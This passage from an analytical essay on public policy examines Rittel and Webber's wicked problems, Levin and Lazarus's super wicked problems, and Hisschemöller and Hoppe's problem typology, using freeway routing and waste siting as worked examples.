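The eighth and ninth properties also concern formulation, and Rittel and Webber illustrate both with street crime. Some people see street crime as a symptom of moral decay, and others blame permissiveness, poverty, wealth or lack of opportunity. Each of these "higher" problems may itself be a symptom of something higher still. Rittel and Webber say that an analyst cannot use logic to decide where to stop, and that the choice depends on the analyst's self-confidence. People inside an organisation tend to see problems at a level below their own, so a police chief asked to name the problems of the police will probably request better hardware.

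Rittel and Webber advise settling a problem at as high a level as possible, because one should not try to cure symptoms. But if every wicked problem can be a symptom of another, the planner is treating a symptom at any level she chooses. They also admit that broader problems are harder to do anything about. A city council can pay for street lights this year, but it has no specific remedy to fund for "moral decay". The advice needs some limit, such as the highest level at which the planner has any power to act, and Rittel and Webber do not give one.

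The ninth property is about evidence. Rittel and Webber say that scientists reject a hypothesis when the effect they expect under certain conditions does not occur. They then imagine a city that hires more police to reduce crime. Arrests and offences both rise, though offences rise slightly more slowly than the national economy grows. A defender of the policy can point to the arrests, or say that crime would have risen more without the extra officers, that an unusual number of criminals arrived, or that it is too early to tell. They conclude that the choice of explanation is logically arbitrary, and that people mostly choose the one that suits their intentions.

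The difficulty Rittel and Webber describe is familiar, but "arbitrary" is too strong a word for it. Suppose a city hires more police and offences rise from 10,000 to 10,300, while in ten similar cities that hired no extra police they rise by an average of 8%. At that rate the city would have had 10,800 offences, which gives some support to the claim that crime would have risen further without the extra police. If offences in the other cities had stayed level, the claim would look much weaker. Neither comparison is a crucial test, because the cities differ in other ways, and physicists also sometimes blame the instrument when a prediction fails. Still, the evidence can make one explanation of crime much more credible than another.

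### Solutions without a final test

A planner choosing a freeway route can always commission another traffic count or draw another route on the map, and she might find a better one by doing so. According to Rittel and Webber, the problem has no criterion for when it is finished, so she stops because she has run out of time, money or patience, or because she likes the route she has.

A planner also cannot prove that she has considered every option. For street crime, Rittel and Webber suggest that a government could disarm the police, repeal the laws against marijuana or car theft, promote moral self-control, shoot all criminals, or give would-be thieves free loot. Some of these are jokes, but no set of rules defines which options are allowed, and whether an unusual idea is feasible depends on judgment and on how far the public trusts the planner. Repealing a law would lower the crime figures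 at once by changing what counts as a crime, but whether that solves the problem depends on what people were objecting to. Repealing the law against car theft will not satisfy a man who wants to keep his car, but repealing the marijuana law may satisfy someone who thought the police should leave marijuana smokers alone.

This is why Rittel and Webber call solutions good or bad rather than true or false. Many people are equally entitled to judge a freeway. They judge it by their own interests and values, and none of them can impose a rule that settles who is right. This applies to judgments of the plan as a whole. Particular claims in its favour, such as that the road will shorten the average journey by ten minutes, are still true or false, and a planner who gets them wrong cannot excuse the error by saying that people have different values.

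Testing a solution is also difficult. Rittel and Webber say that nobody can appraise its full consequences until they have run their course, which may take a very long time, and later harm may outweigh the early benefits. But a partial test may be good enough for many purposes. If traffic is as slow five years after the freeway opens as it was before, the city has learned something important, even though the road will go on affecting people for decades. Rittel and Webber rely on partial tests themselves when they say that the methods of the professions "have just not worked" on many social problems. They could not know this if every judgment had to wait for the last consequence.

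### Consequences and responsibility

The freeway is also their example of a solution that nobody can try out first. A city cannot build one to see how it works and then easily correct it, because by then it has spent the money and changed many people's lives. The effects of an experimental school curriculum likewise last into the pupils' adult lives. Trying to undo the damage creates further wicked problems.

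The heading of this property covers every solution to a wicked problem, but Rittel and Webber's argument for it depends on two conditions. They write that every trial counts whenever actions are effectively irreversible and their consequences last a long time. A freeway meets both conditions. Adjusting a tax rate, which they also count as a wicked problem, meets them less well, because a legislature can restore the old rate the next year, although some firms may have closed in the meantime.

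Even if a city gets only one attempt, other cities might learn from it. Rittel and Webber try to rule this out by claiming that every wicked problem is essentially unique. A city planning a subway may look like San Francisco, but they would advise against copying San Francisco's solutions directly, because differences in commuting habits or in where people live may outweigh all the similarities. There "always might be" a further difference of overriding importance. This shows that planners can never be certain a borrowed solution will work, but not that borrowing usually fails, since San Francisco's ticket barriers may suit another city even if its routes do not.

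The tenth property is a moral claim about planners. Rittel and Webber take from the philosopher Karl Popper the idea that scientific hypotheses are offered for others to refute, so scientists do not blame a colleague whose hypothesis fails if she followed the rules. Planners have no such immunity, because other people have to live with the results. This is hard to reconcile with what Rittel and Webber say about testing solutions. If a plan's consequences continue almost without limit and nobody can trace them in advance, a planner who is liable for all of them is liable for things she could not have known. It would be more reasonable to hold her responsible for harms she could have foreseen or for ignoring warnings, but Rittel and Webber do not draw this distinction.

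### Nearly all public problems, and no classes among them

Rittel and Webber say that wicked problems include nearly all public policy issues, such as where to put a freeway, how to adjust a tax rate, how to change a school curriculum or how to confront crime. Churchman left Rittel's seminar with the impression that only places of play, such as nursery schools and universities, had any other kind of problem. Many later writers instead use "wicked" for a few unusually difficult problems. In *Super Wicked Problems and Climate Change*, Lazarus (2009) gives AIDS, healthcare and terrorism as classic examples.

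If this is right, a typology with four cells would be of little use to officials, because nearly every public problem would belong in the cell where both knowledge and values are contested.

Yet Rittel and Webber's account of the past suggests that the other cells were not always empty. They credit the professions with sewers, clean water and paved streets, and call the problems behind these achievements "relatively easy". They also say that, a few years earlier, nearly all Americans had accepted full employment, high productivity and plenty of consumer goods as a strategy that would make everyone better off. That agreement broke down when people noticed that raw materials end up as pollution, and some of the young middle class turned against consumption altogether. So a problem can apparently become wicked when people stop agreeing about it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that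 planning problems are *inherently* wicked, but it fits well with a typology based on agreement, in which a problem can change cells.

The other conflict is over whether wicked problems form classes. Mathematicians can group equations into families because the same technique works on every member. Rittel and Webber deny that wicked problems form classes in this sense, and they say that part of the art of dealing with them is "not knowing too early which type of solution to apply". A planner who places a problem in a cell of a typology on the first day and then follows the procedure recommended for that cell would ignore this warning.

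The disagreement is narrower than it looks, however. The tables discussed so far mostly recommend a way of deciding, such as bargaining or a vote of experts, and leave the solution open. Rittel and Webber do something similar when they recommend one way of working, argument among the participants, for wicked problems in general. So they do treat wicked problems as a class for the purpose of choosing a procedure. What they reject is the further step of inferring the content of a solution from the type of problem. (A later critique, *Problematizing ‘wickedness’*, rejects the whole concept on philosophical and practical grounds.)

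### Taming a problem too early

Rittel and Webber think it morally objectionable for a planner to treat a wicked problem as if it were tame, or to tame one prematurely. Churchman had already made this moral point, more severely, in his editorial. He wrote that people try to tame a wicked problem either by creating an atmosphere of good feeling or consensus, or by solving only a piece of it, as in operations research (the use of mathematical models to improve decisions). He thought the analyst tames only the problem's growl, which hides the danger without removing it.

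An invented freeway decision shows how this can happen. Route A costs $100 million and forces 400 families to move. Route B costs $130 million and forces 50 families to move. If an analyst compares construction costs alone, route A is cheaper by $30 million. If she adds $100,000 for each family that has to move, route A comes to $140 million and route B to $135 million. Route B becomes the cheaper option once the figure exceeds about $86,000 per family. The hard question is what figure to use for a family's forced move, or whether to use one at all. Rittel and Webber make the same point about optimisation models in general. The wicked part of the problem is deciding which options to include, what the constraints are and how to measure performance.

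Churchman thinks it is a weak defence for the analyst to say that she stated her assumptions in the report. A large computer program and months of expensive data collection give a manager the impression that the analyst has dealt with most of the problem, and a sentence of warning does little to correct it. His principle is that anyone who tries to tame part of a wicked problem, but not the whole, is morally wrong. He admits that this would seem ridiculous to many management scientists, whose teachers told them to work only on feasible problems. Taken literally, it would also forbid a traffic engineer to count cars unless she was ready to decide how the whole city should develop. Churchman ends with the more modest question of how far analysts must go to make managers understand which parts of the problem remain untamed.

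Rittel and Webber's word "prematurely" implies that there is a right time to tame a problem, and they accept that operations research becomes usable once the most important decisions have been made. So the analyst with the two routes can use a formula if the people affected have already argued about whether the city needs a freeway and how much the loss of a home should count, but she is wrong to settle those questions herself through her choice of formula. Rittel and Webber give no test for when that argument has gone on long enough, and their claim that wicked problems have no stopping rule implies that there can't be one.

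### Planning as argument

Rittel and Webber propose a remedy in only a few lines. They say planners should give up the fixed sequence of phases and treat planning as a process of argument, in which the participants gradually form a picture of the problem and its solution together while constantly making and criticising judgments.

In the freeway case, an engineer might first ask which of the two routes is better. A resident of the threatened district objects that most of the drivers come from the suburbs and are only passing through. A shopkeeper replies that his customers come by car. Somebody then asks whether a bus lane would bring in the customers without the demolition, so the engineer counts bus passengers, which she had no reason to do before. The group is no longer asking which route to build, so it needs different information.

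*Why Horst W. J. Rittel Matters*, a later account of Rittel's ideas, explains that this takes many people because no one person can keep track of everything that matters in a wicked problem, and because the participants need to agree on goals as well as on actions that would achieve them. It describes argument as the key to taming wicked problems, and perhaps the only method, and adds that Rittel set out to develop ways of supporting and tracking arguments during design. So Rittel objected to an expert taming a problem alone and too soon, not to taming itself.

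The proposal does not cover the case where people argue well and still disagree, the same gap Wesselink and Hoppe later found in post-normal science. Rittel and Webber come close to admitting this at the end of their article. They consider leaving decisions to wise experts and politicians, but object that such an expert is just another player in a political game, promoting a private idea of the good. They also consider offering people a wider range of services and surroundings, so that more of them get what they want. This may help with housing, where people can choose different homes, but residents of a district cannot each choose whether a freeway goes through it. They conclude that none of these tactics resolves the difficult questions, because society has no theory for determining which distribution of benefits is best.

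### The warning about small steps

Rittel and Webber warn against proceeding in small steps, which policy analysts call incrementalism, even though it seems to follow from their own premises. If plans have unpredictable and lasting effects, and a planner has no right to be wrong, then the planner has good reason to avoid large irreversible actions.

Rittel and Webber worry that a small improvement at too low a level can make the larger problem harder to solve. Suppose an office computerises an administrative procedure. The work becomes cheaper and easier, but the new system was built around the existing organisation, which makes any later reorganisation more expensive, and the people who now control the information may resist changes to their role. A council that widens a congested road one junction at a time could have the same problem if each widening encourages more people to buy homes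 they can reach only by car.

Rittel and Webber's warning about small steps is sound, but they do not compare the danger with that of large steps. A mistaken reorganisation of the whole office may be just as hard to reverse and will probably do more damage. In *Beyond Wickedness*, Gilligan and Vandenbergh think that "muddling through", the political scientist Charles Lindblom's approach of taking small steps, gives lawmakers more practical guidance on climate policy than the concept of a wicked problem does.

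### Super wicked problems

If nearly every policy problem is wicked, the word does not distinguish the especially hard ones. The political scientist Kelly Levin and three colleagues therefore introduced "super wicked" problems in a 2007 conference paper, with climate change as the main example. The paper listed three extra features, which the law professor Lazarus took up and made better known. *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems* (Levin, Cashore and colleagues, 2012) added a fourth.

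One feature is that time is running out. When an attempt to introduce universal health care in the United States failed in 1993, its supporters could regroup, and the issue returned under President Obama. Levin and colleagues argue that climate policy may not get a second chance, because the climate keeps changing while people negotiate. Lazarus compares the atmosphere to a bathtub that fills faster than it drains. If ten litres a minute run in and four run out, the tub still gains three litres a minute after the tap is turned down to seven. Governments therefore need larger emissions cuts the longer they wait.

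Another feature is that the people who want to end the problem are also causing it. Levin and colleagues apply this to ordinary life, in which even a campaigner for lower emissions heats a house and travels. They report that homes produced about 17% of carbon dioxide emissions in the United States and passenger vehicles 20%. Lazarus focuses instead on power, arguing that the countries best placed to act caused much of the problem, will suffer least in the near term, and can most easily ignore demands from others. The obstacle Lazarus describes seems more serious, since a campaigner who drives to a meeting can still vote for a carbon tax, while a powerful country that expects little harm may not want one.

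Super wicked problems also have only a weak central authority to deal with them, or none at all. No world government can set emission limits, and even a strong treaty would need action by states, industries and cities that answer to different bodies.

In 2012, Levin and colleagues added a fourth feature, that policies discount the future irrationally. Most people value a benefit less if it comes later, and economists do not regard this as a mistake in itself. It becomes a problem when the discount is much steeper for the near future than for the distant future. A smoker may prefer one cigarette now to two tomorrow, but also prefer two in a year and a day to one in a year. When the year has passed, she reverses her choice. Governments likewise promise to cut emissions later, then find the cost too high when the date arrives. Levin and colleagues say this results partly from the other three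 features.

These features have little to do with whether people agree. Levin and colleagues describe climate science as well developed, and they say that decision makers generally accept the goal of keeping warming below 2°C. On both axes they thus report more agreement than one would expect for a wicked problem. Governments fail to act even though they broadly accept the evidence and the target, and a table based on agreement has no place to record that. (People do disagree sharply about who should make the cuts and who should pay for them, so the agreement on values is shallower than the common target suggests.)

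Both accounts recommend that governments adopt policies that limit their own later choices. Lazarus wants climate laws that later politicians would find hard to weaken and easy to strengthen. In *The Super Wicked Problem of Donald Trump* (Lazarus, 2020), he acknowledges, "a bit embarrassingly", that events had proved parts of his earlier analysis wrong. Levin and colleagues object to "big bang" laws that require everyone to change at once, because such laws either fail to win support or cause shocks that make people resist them. They prefer modest policies that build support and gradually cover more people.

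This looks like the incrementalism that Rittel and Webber warned against, but Levin and colleagues make use of the effect that prompted the warning, which is that one step can make it harder to change course later. Once the office had computerised its procedure, going back or reorganising became more expensive. A subsidy for solar panels may likewise become harder to repeal if it creates an industry whose owners and workers defend it. Whether such a lock-in is good depends on the policy's direction, which people have to agree on before they can choose the first step.

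## What are Hisschemöller and Hoppe's structured and unstructured problems?

Rittel and Webber warned planners not to tame a wicked problem too early. Two decades later, Matthijs Hisschemöller and Robert Hoppe built a typology around much the same mistake. Their *Coping with intractable controversies* appeared in 1995 and again as a book chapter in 2001. They wanted to explain why some policy disputes never seem to end, and they argued that the government is often working on a simpler problem than the one its opponents see. Hoppe restated the typology in his book *The Governance of Problems* (2010).

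### Four types and four strategies

For a structured problem, where facts and values are both settled, the strategy is ruling. An agency applies rules, and experts decide what to do within them. Hoppe thinks many medical problems are structured, since nearly everyone wants doctors to prevent disease and relieve pain, and there are tested treatments that do both.

Hisschemöller (2005), in *Participation as Knowledge Production and the Limits of Democracy*, takes Britain as the closest real example. British advisers often reported to ministers in confidence, and their published reports rarely recorded dissent. The public trusted the advisers more for their standing than for their arguments. Scientists in such a system can still disagree, but nobody expects their disagreement to affect policy.

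When people agree on the goal but dispute the means, as with obesity or fine dust in the air, the strategy is negotiation. Christensen recommended bargaining for the opposite cell, where people dispute the goal, but people who share a goal can also have conflicting interests. If nobody knows whether speed cameras or crash barriers save more lives, the firms that make them will each favour the answer that sells their product, and somebody has to pay for a measure that may fail. Each side recruits scientists, who become advocates. Hisschemöller's model is American politics, with its open lobbying and constant challenges to official advisers. He says deals are possible as long as people can rank their preferences on a single scale and trade along it.

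Negotiation settles who pays, but it does little to find out what works. Hisschemöller more or less says so. Coalitions ignore findings that don't fit their position or use them against their opponents, and he cites the political scientist Paul Sabatier's estimate that learning across coalitions takes at least ten years. Even then, coalitions usually listen only after a disaster or a loss of public support. Negotiation is therefore a poor way to reduce the uncertainty that defines this cell. Assigning it to the cell seems to describe what governments do with such problems more than what they should do.

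When people agree on the facts but disagree about the goals, the strategy is accommodation. The Dutch political scientist Arend Lijphart introduced the term to describe the politics of the Netherlands between 1917 and 1967, when society was divided into blocs and an open contest for a majority could have led to the oppression of minorities. In this strategy, experts act as mediators. In the abortion debate, for example, a doctor could explain to both camps how a compulsory second consultation would work without saying whether abortion is right.

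Hoppe also puts capital punishment and gun control in this cell, which American scholars call "morality policy". That seems doubtful, because people often disagree about whether the death penalty deters murder and about what a gun ban would do.

The strategy for an unstructured problem is learning, and experts help find out what the problem is. Hoppe's examples include nuclear power in the Netherlands in the 1980s and xenotransplantation, which is transplanting animal organs into people.

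Hisschemöller and Hoppe recommend learning as the response to unstructured problems, but there is not much reason to think it happens by itself. In *The politicality of problem structuring*, Hoppe and Turnbull expect these problems to produce unstable politics driven by populist leaders, with some haphazard learning at best. This is close to the "inspiration" that Thompson and Tuden offered for the same cell.

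| Type | Strategy | Experts act as | What Hoppe and Turnbull expect in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | Ruling | Problem solvers | A closed professional community applies rules |
| Moderately structured, means disputed | Negotiation | Advocates | Stable coalitions bargain and search for answers |
| Moderately structured, ends disputed | Accommodation | Mediators | Unstable networks try to manage the conflict |
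| Unstructured | Learning | Problem finders | People follow a leader or experiment ad hoc |

Sources use confusingly different names for the two middle types. The table labels them by what people disagree about, but Hoppe (2010) labels them by what people agree about, so his "moderately structured (ends)" is the type with disputed means. Hisschemöller calls the type with disputed ends "badly structured". Hoppe and Turnbull use "uncertainty" for disputed means and "ambivalence" for disputed ends, which is probably the clearest pair. ANZSOG avoids the confusion by stating what people agree on.

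### Simon's ill-structured problems

The idea of structure owes much to Herbert Simon, an American scholar who studied organisations and problem solving by computers. His article on ill-structured problems was published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 1973, the same year as Rittel and Webber's *Dilemmas*. As Hoppe and Turnbull explain, a problem is well structured when a solver can couple it to a solution that removes it for all practical purposes. Solving it is like doing an exercise in a mathematics textbook. Simon thought most problems are ill-structured. Well-structured problems are those that professionals have already worked on for a long time, dividing them into parts and adding constraints one after another.

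When a client asks an architect for "a pleasant house", the architect cannot yet say what would count as success. She then learns that the budget is €400,000, the plot allows two storeys and the family needs four bedrooms. Once enough of these points are settled, she can hand the choice of boiler to a heating engineer.

If Simon is right, structured problems are ones that people had to structure first. A city engineer who looks up the size of a sewer pipe in a table is using answers that earlier engineers had to work out. People solve problems by structuring them, so it is reasonable to want a problem to be structured, but it is a mistake to treat it as structured before anyone has done that work.

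A problem can be ill-structured in Simon's sense without any conflict over values. The architect could be designing a house for herself and still not know what she wants or how to get it. Hisschemöller and Hoppe, by contrast, ask whether a group of people agree.

### Is an unstructured problem the same as a wicked one?

Hoppe treats unstructured problems and wicked problems as the same. He says Rittel and Webber called unstructured problems wicked because any attempt to solve them immediately creates new dissent and sharper conflict. This is more his interpretation than their argument, which also relied on points such as the permanence of a freeway.

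Hoppe and Turnbull try to explain most of the ten properties of wicked problems. They attribute five to the weakness of the available answers, which in their theory comes from uncertain knowledge and disputed norms. They connect another, that every wicked problem can be a symptom of a further one, with the systems theorist Russell Ackoff's idea of a "mess", a set of problems so entangled that nobody can treat one separately. They argue that each problem is unique and allows no second chances because politics keeps changing.

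That last step is hard to accept, since the reason a city cannot unbuild a dam has little to do with politics. One way to check it is to ask whether each property could still hold if everyone agreed on the facts and values.

| Property | Could it hold under full agreement? |
|---|---|
| 1. No definitive formulation | Mostly no. People who agree on what matters can usually agree on a description, although a new idea for a solution may call for new facts. |
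| 2. No stopping rule | Mostly no. They can agree on a result that is good enough. |
| 3. Solutions are good or bad, not true or false | Yes, but it does little harm if everyone reaches the same verdict. |
| 4. No immediate or final test | Yes. Nobody can check this year whether a nuclear waste store will last ten thousand years. |
| 5. Every attempt counts | Yes. A dam is no easier to remove because everyone wanted it. |
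| 6. No complete list of solutions | Yes. People who all want fewer road deaths can still overlook a good measure. |
| 7. Essentially unique | Yes. The first moon landing had no precedent. |
| 8. A symptom of another problem | Yes. Everyone may agree that a town floods because landowners upstream felled the forest. |
| 9. Many possible explanations | No, if people agree on the causes. |
| 10. No right to be wrong | Yes. People blame an engineer whose bridge collapses even if nobody objected to the bridge. |

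Disagreement more or less explains the first, second and ninth properties, and it explains why the third is troublesome. A problem that nobody disagrees about could have the other six.

How much this matters depends on whether the knowledge axis measures certainty or consensus. A planner who is certain what the dam will do doesn't need a trial. But if the engineers merely agree, having only one attempt matters a great deal, because they could all be wrong. An official who relies on their consensus and leaves the decision to routine procedures could be taking a large risk without noticing, since the typology doesn't account for it.

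Conversely, suppose parents and teachers disagree over whether school should start at eight or nine. They dispute the effect on learning and how much family breakfasts matter compared with the needs of working parents. This problem is unstructured by Hisschemöller and Hoppe's definitions, but the school can try nine o'clock for a term and change back.

Hoppe complains that some writers on government reform call a problem wicked whenever it crosses departmental boundaries. By that standard, he argues, the moon landing would be extremely wicked. His complaint is reasonable, but his example also shows that a problem he counts as structured can be unique and leave little room for error.

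### Why policymakers prefer structured problems

The argument about intractable controversies begins with what policymakers want, and Hoppe bases it on psychology. Politicians receive more information than they can absorb, so they try to get results with as little thought as possible. They also have to justify themselves to people whose support they need, so Hoppe, following the psychologist Philip Tetlock, expects them to ask first what those people will accept. A technical problem helps with both, because it narrows the search to familiar solutions and experts take over much of the work.

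If the conflict is too obvious to deny, Hoppe expects policymakers to concede as little as they can. They will say that everyone shares the goal and only the method is in doubt, or that the facts are clear and only a moral question remains. They would rather not admit, even to themselves, that both the facts and the values are unsettled.

A simplified definition then leaves out something that matters to other people. Hisschemöller says this can happen because officials wrongly assume either that they have all the relevant knowledge or that they have considered all the relevant values. He thinks democracies are much worse at dealing with missing knowledge than with missing values. Politicians accept that citizens have different interests and values, but they tend to treat citizens' rival factual claims as matters for science or as interests in disguise.

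Hisschemöller's best example is the British public inquiry, at which citizens can challenge a planned project in detail. An inspector decides which arguments count as expert claims and weighs them like a judge. He calls this an elegant way to keep rival hypotheses out of politics. One could defend this practice, because an inspector with months to study the evidence may well examine it more carefully than a parliament would. His complaint is that ministers and members of parliament never have to answer the claims themselves.

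Finally, the people whose view is missing begin to protest, and the government tries to answer its own question better, perhaps by ordering another technical study or offering more money. The protesters see this as evasion, and when they persist, officials consider them irrational. After a few rounds, neither side has much reason to listen. Hisschemöller and Hoppe think a controversy becomes intractable when policymakers keep responding this way.

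Each step is plausible, but it is less clear how often the whole sequence occurs. Hoppe's examples of successful technical framing are the European Union since the 1950s, which he calls a "most successful technocratic project", and the World Bank's development programmes in Indonesia. So policymakers can apparently present contested matters as technical for decades and still get a great deal done. Anyone who looks backwards from intractable controversies will find simplified definitions, because nearly every policy has one, but will miss the ministries that simplified a problem and received no complaints.

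### Solving the wrong problem

Hisschemöller and Hoppe call the result the wrong problem. In statistics, an error of the first kind is finding an effect that isn't there, and an error of the second kind is missing one that is. Solving a wrongly defined problem is an error of the third kind. Hoppe's rule is that policy designers should prefer a rough answer to the right problem over a finished answer to the wrong one.

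Hoppe defines the error of using the wrong problem definition as a lasting mismatch between the problem that officials are processing and the problem that citizens experience. He cannot define it as a failure to match the real problem, because he says problems are constructions that people put forward to persuade others. But a mismatch with citizens is not always an error, because citizens can be mistaken. If residents blame a factory for illnesses that a virus is causing, a health office that looks for the virus is still doing the right thing.

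An official's definition of a problem is wrong in a fairly ordinary sense if it leaves out a true claim or a value that people are entitled to have considered. If it leaves out a claim that is false but widely believed, the definition may be correct, but the official will still face controversy and needs to address the false claim openly.

People sometimes define a problem wrongly on purpose, and more analysis will not correct this kind of error. Hoppe and Turnbull cite the management scholars Ian Mitroff and Abraham Silvers, who describe "dirty rotten strategies" in which people call a problem well structured while knowing that it isn't.

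### A waste site nobody wants

Hisschemöller and Hoppe illustrate their argument with the siting of hazardous-waste facilities. Officials and journalists often describe the opposition as NIMBY, short for "not in my back yard", which implies that residents accept the need for a site but want it near somebody else. Laws and Susskind (1991), in *Changing perspectives on the facility siting process*, call the label unfairly pejorative, but they also describe such facilities as regionally necessary.

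Experts and residents also judge risk by different criteria. Renn, Webler and Johnson, in *Public Participation in Hazard Management*, report that professionals look mainly at expected losses over a period of time, while the public cares more about long-term effects, unfair siting, lack of personal control and how quickly new technology enters people's surroundings. People also doubt that anyone can monitor a facility well enough to catch problems.

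In a hypothetical example of this sequence, a state agency needs a waste incinerator and treats the choice of site as a structured problem. Its engineers estimate that the chance of a serious leak is 1 in 1,000 a year and that a leak would cause $20 million in damage, so the expected loss is $20,000 a year. They choose the town with the best geology and announce the decision.

The town protests. The agency concludes that this is a conflict of interests after all and offers the town $500,000 a year, twenty-five times the expected loss. When the town refuses, officials decide the residents are greedy or irrational and consider offering $1 million.

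But some residents never believed the figure of 1 in 1,000. They remember that the last operator in the area skipped its inspections, and they think a leak would happen about once in twenty years. On that estimate the expected loss is $1 million a year, twice the first offer. Other residents want to know why the state always picks towns like theirs, and a few ask why local industry produces so much waste. A larger offer might satisfy the first group, but it doesn't answer the others' questions, and it may even persuade some of them that the danger is greater than the agency admits.

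Hisschemöller describes this kind of failure in general terms. Negotiation suits a conflict of interests, but officials use it with people who are making a claim about what is true. The residents then look for an institution that will treat the truth as separate from anyone's interests, usually a court in the United States.

The New Jersey case shows how long such a conflict can last, though it doesn't settle who was right. *Getting to Maybe* (2000), an article on communication about siting, began as a 1985 report for the state's siting commission. According to the summary that now introduces it, New Jersey never sited a facility and didn't follow most of the article's advice. The case therefore can't show that a better process would have produced a site. The lack of a site may not be a failure either, depending on whether firms cut their waste or just sent it to another town.

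### Problem structuring

Hisschemöller and Hoppe's remedy, which they call problem structuring, is to involve people who see the problem differently, compare their views, and then have politicians choose a definition and give reasons for it. In 2001 they described it as political activity that produces information on divergent views, with the aim of "a politically plausible choice of authoritative problem definition". The participants don't have to reach a consensus, because the politicians decide. This fills part of the gap left by Rittel and Webber, who recommended argument without saying who would end it.

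Hoppe divides the work into four steps. The designer asks first why people find a situation a mess, then what gaps exist between this situation and a better one, then which of those gaps somebody could bridge, and finally where the real opportunities for improvement lie. The order is partly for teaching, since in practice people go back and forth between the steps.

For car traffic, the designer might begin with complaints about jams, noise and dirty air. She would use people's own accounts as well as official statistics, because the statistics cover only what somebody already thought worth counting. She then tries several ways of seeing the same complaints. Hoppe gives three for the Netherlands. On a green view, people want to drive too much. On a technical view, the country needs better means of transport. On an individualist view, the country should give drivers the roads they want and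 charge them sensibly.

Each view breaks down into two smaller problems that somebody could work on.

| View | Smaller problems |
|---|---|
| Green | Stop or slow the growth in demand for travel; spread demand over time and place |
| Technical | Replace car trips with other transport; design new kinds of infrastructure |
| Individualist | Expand roads to meet demand; use existing roads better by charging per mile |

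Hoppe says that the six are not mutually exclusive and that together they cover all the major dimensions, even if the package is a little clumsy. Some are compatible. For example, a charge per mile could spread traffic over the day, which is also a goal of the green view. But a government cannot easily slow the growth of driving while it expands roads to meet every increase in demand, so a package that includes both may just be a way to avoid choosing between them.

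Structured problems are much easier to divide. In 2002 the Dutch government decided to cut the administrative costs of its rules by a quarter. The housing and environment ministry calculated that its own rules cost citizens and firms €1,765 million a year and that it should cut this by €505 million. It gave each policy area to a team and had a separate group add up the savings. No one had to agree on what the problem was, because the target had already defined it.

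Some official bodies have adopted parts of this approach. *Problem Structure*, guidance from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, asks analysts to place a problem on a spectrum from structured and technical to unstructured. Because stakeholders may see the structure differently, it suggests repeating the exercise from each one's point of view, which is a sensible way to handle the question of whose agreement counts.

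Bringing in rival views helps mainly because each side has a motive to attack the other's assumptions. In the incinerator case, the residents had a very good reason to question the engineers' assumption about inspections, while the engineers had none. Still, Hisschemöller admits that the idea that people construct problems differently doesn't imply that citizens should participate. The economist Joseph Schumpeter started from a similar idea and concluded that citizens should not even write letters to policymakers. Hisschemöller also takes seriously the political theorist Yaron Ezrahi's worry that participation makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for a decision. Leaving the final choice to politicians partly addresses that worry, provided they admit that the choice was theirs.

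### Puzzling and powering

Hoppe takes the terms "puzzling" and "powering" from the political scientist Hugh Heclo. Puzzling means working out what the problem is and what might help. Powering means winning the support or overcoming the opposition that decides which view prevails. Hoppe insists that policymaking is always both at once, and compares the policy designer to a chess player whose next move depends on a boxer's knockout punch.

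Both are necessary because analysis doesn't end by itself. A group could compare definitions of the traffic problem for years, so at some point a minister has to stop the discussion and act. She will usually leave part of the problem unsolved, and Hoppe expects her to respond to that part with symbolic policy, such as a statement of concern without funding. He views such policy more favorably than most writers do. It can mislead voters, but the minister also uses it to acknowledge that some people still have a problem, which can keep the issue on the agenda.

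Puzzling and powering do not have equal influence, however. Hoppe and Turnbull say that people with power can exploit group loyalty and the wish for simple answers, so problem structuring tends to drift back towards structured definitions. They also expect a government that receives several plausible definitions to choose the one closest to the problem it already wanted to solve.

This objection to the remedy is serious, and Hoppe accepts much of it. In *Responsible and hopeful governance of problems*, the last chapter of his 2010 book, he concedes that people may use problem-structuring methods as another way of fighting over policy. The waste agency could invite only residents who need the jobs, hold the meetings before anyone has studied how to reduce the waste, and then choose its original site. Its position would be stronger than before because it could say it had listened.

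An elected government is entitled to prefer its own definition, so getting its way proves little. The reasons it gives are more informative. If the agency explains why it still believes the figure of 1 in 1,000 after hearing about the skipped inspections, the residents can check and challenge the explanation. If its decision never mentions the inspections, the meetings probably made no difference.

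Hoppe's advice on timing has a similar weakness. He thinks designers should allow more time for study and discussion if people show no sign of converging on one or a few views of the problem. In the waste case, the delay might prevent a bad decision, but it would also benefit any firm that is storing its waste cheaply.

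## Do real problems fall into distinct types?

In the waste example, the agency went wrong by treating an unstructured problem as a structured one. This criticism is valid only if the dispute already had a type before the agency chose how to handle it. Scholars disagree about whether problems have types in this sense.

Some treat wicked problems as a real class, distinct from tame ones. If they are right, an official using the typology has to recognise which class a problem belongs to. Others think problems are wicked to a greater or lesser degree, in which case she would have to measure how wicked a problem is and decide where to draw a line. A third group holds that "wicked" expresses a judgment by political actors, which may change even if the circumstances stay the same. On this view, she would have to ask who is making the judgment.

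### Wicked problems as a class

Most readers think Rittel and Webber discovered a distinct class of problems, which they called wicked. The case for this view starts from how wicked problems differ from merely hard ones. Even a very hard chess puzzle has a test of success that everyone accepts, while the incinerator dispute has none, which looks like a difference in kind.

*Interpreting the Distinction between Wicked and Tame Problems through the Cybernetic Concepts* defends part of this. It argues that wicked and tame are types of difficulty rather than degrees, but that they describe how people perceive and respond to the various aspects of a problem, not types of problem. One can therefore accept that there are two kinds of difficulty and still think most public problems contain both. For example, a freeway planner may have a very good test for how thick the concrete should be but no accepted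 test for whether the city needs the road.

Rittel and Webber roughly assigned tame problems to science and engineering and wicked problems to society. *Wicked tendencies in policy problems* (2017) examines climate change, genetically modified foods and hydraulic fracturing (breaking up rock underground to release gas), three debates in which scientific knowledge is central. It concludes that all policy problems can show wicked tendencies, however much scientific information decision makers have. The cases show that a problem can be wicked even when there is plenty of science about it. They are weaker evidence for the claim about all policy problems, since all three were already famous controversies. *The wicked, wicked problems*, from the Institute for Futures Studies, also criticizes Rittel and Webber's boundary, which it attributes to an outdated pessimism about the social sciences.

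In *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, Peters and Tarpey (2019) took the criteria for wicked problems literally and surveyed policy experts about which problems meet them. The experts thought few problems, if any, had all the attributes. According to ANZSOG's *What's so wicked about wicked problems?* (2019), Peters had already argued that relatively few of the problems governments face are wicked under a strict definition. This differs from Rittel and Webber's view that nearly all of them are.

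The membership rule, which requires all ten properties, may explain some of this gap. Suppose experts found each property in 80% of problems, and the properties occurred independently. The average problem would have eight of the ten, but only about 11% of problems would have them all (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). Several of the properties actually go together, so the share would be higher, but the rule is still demanding.

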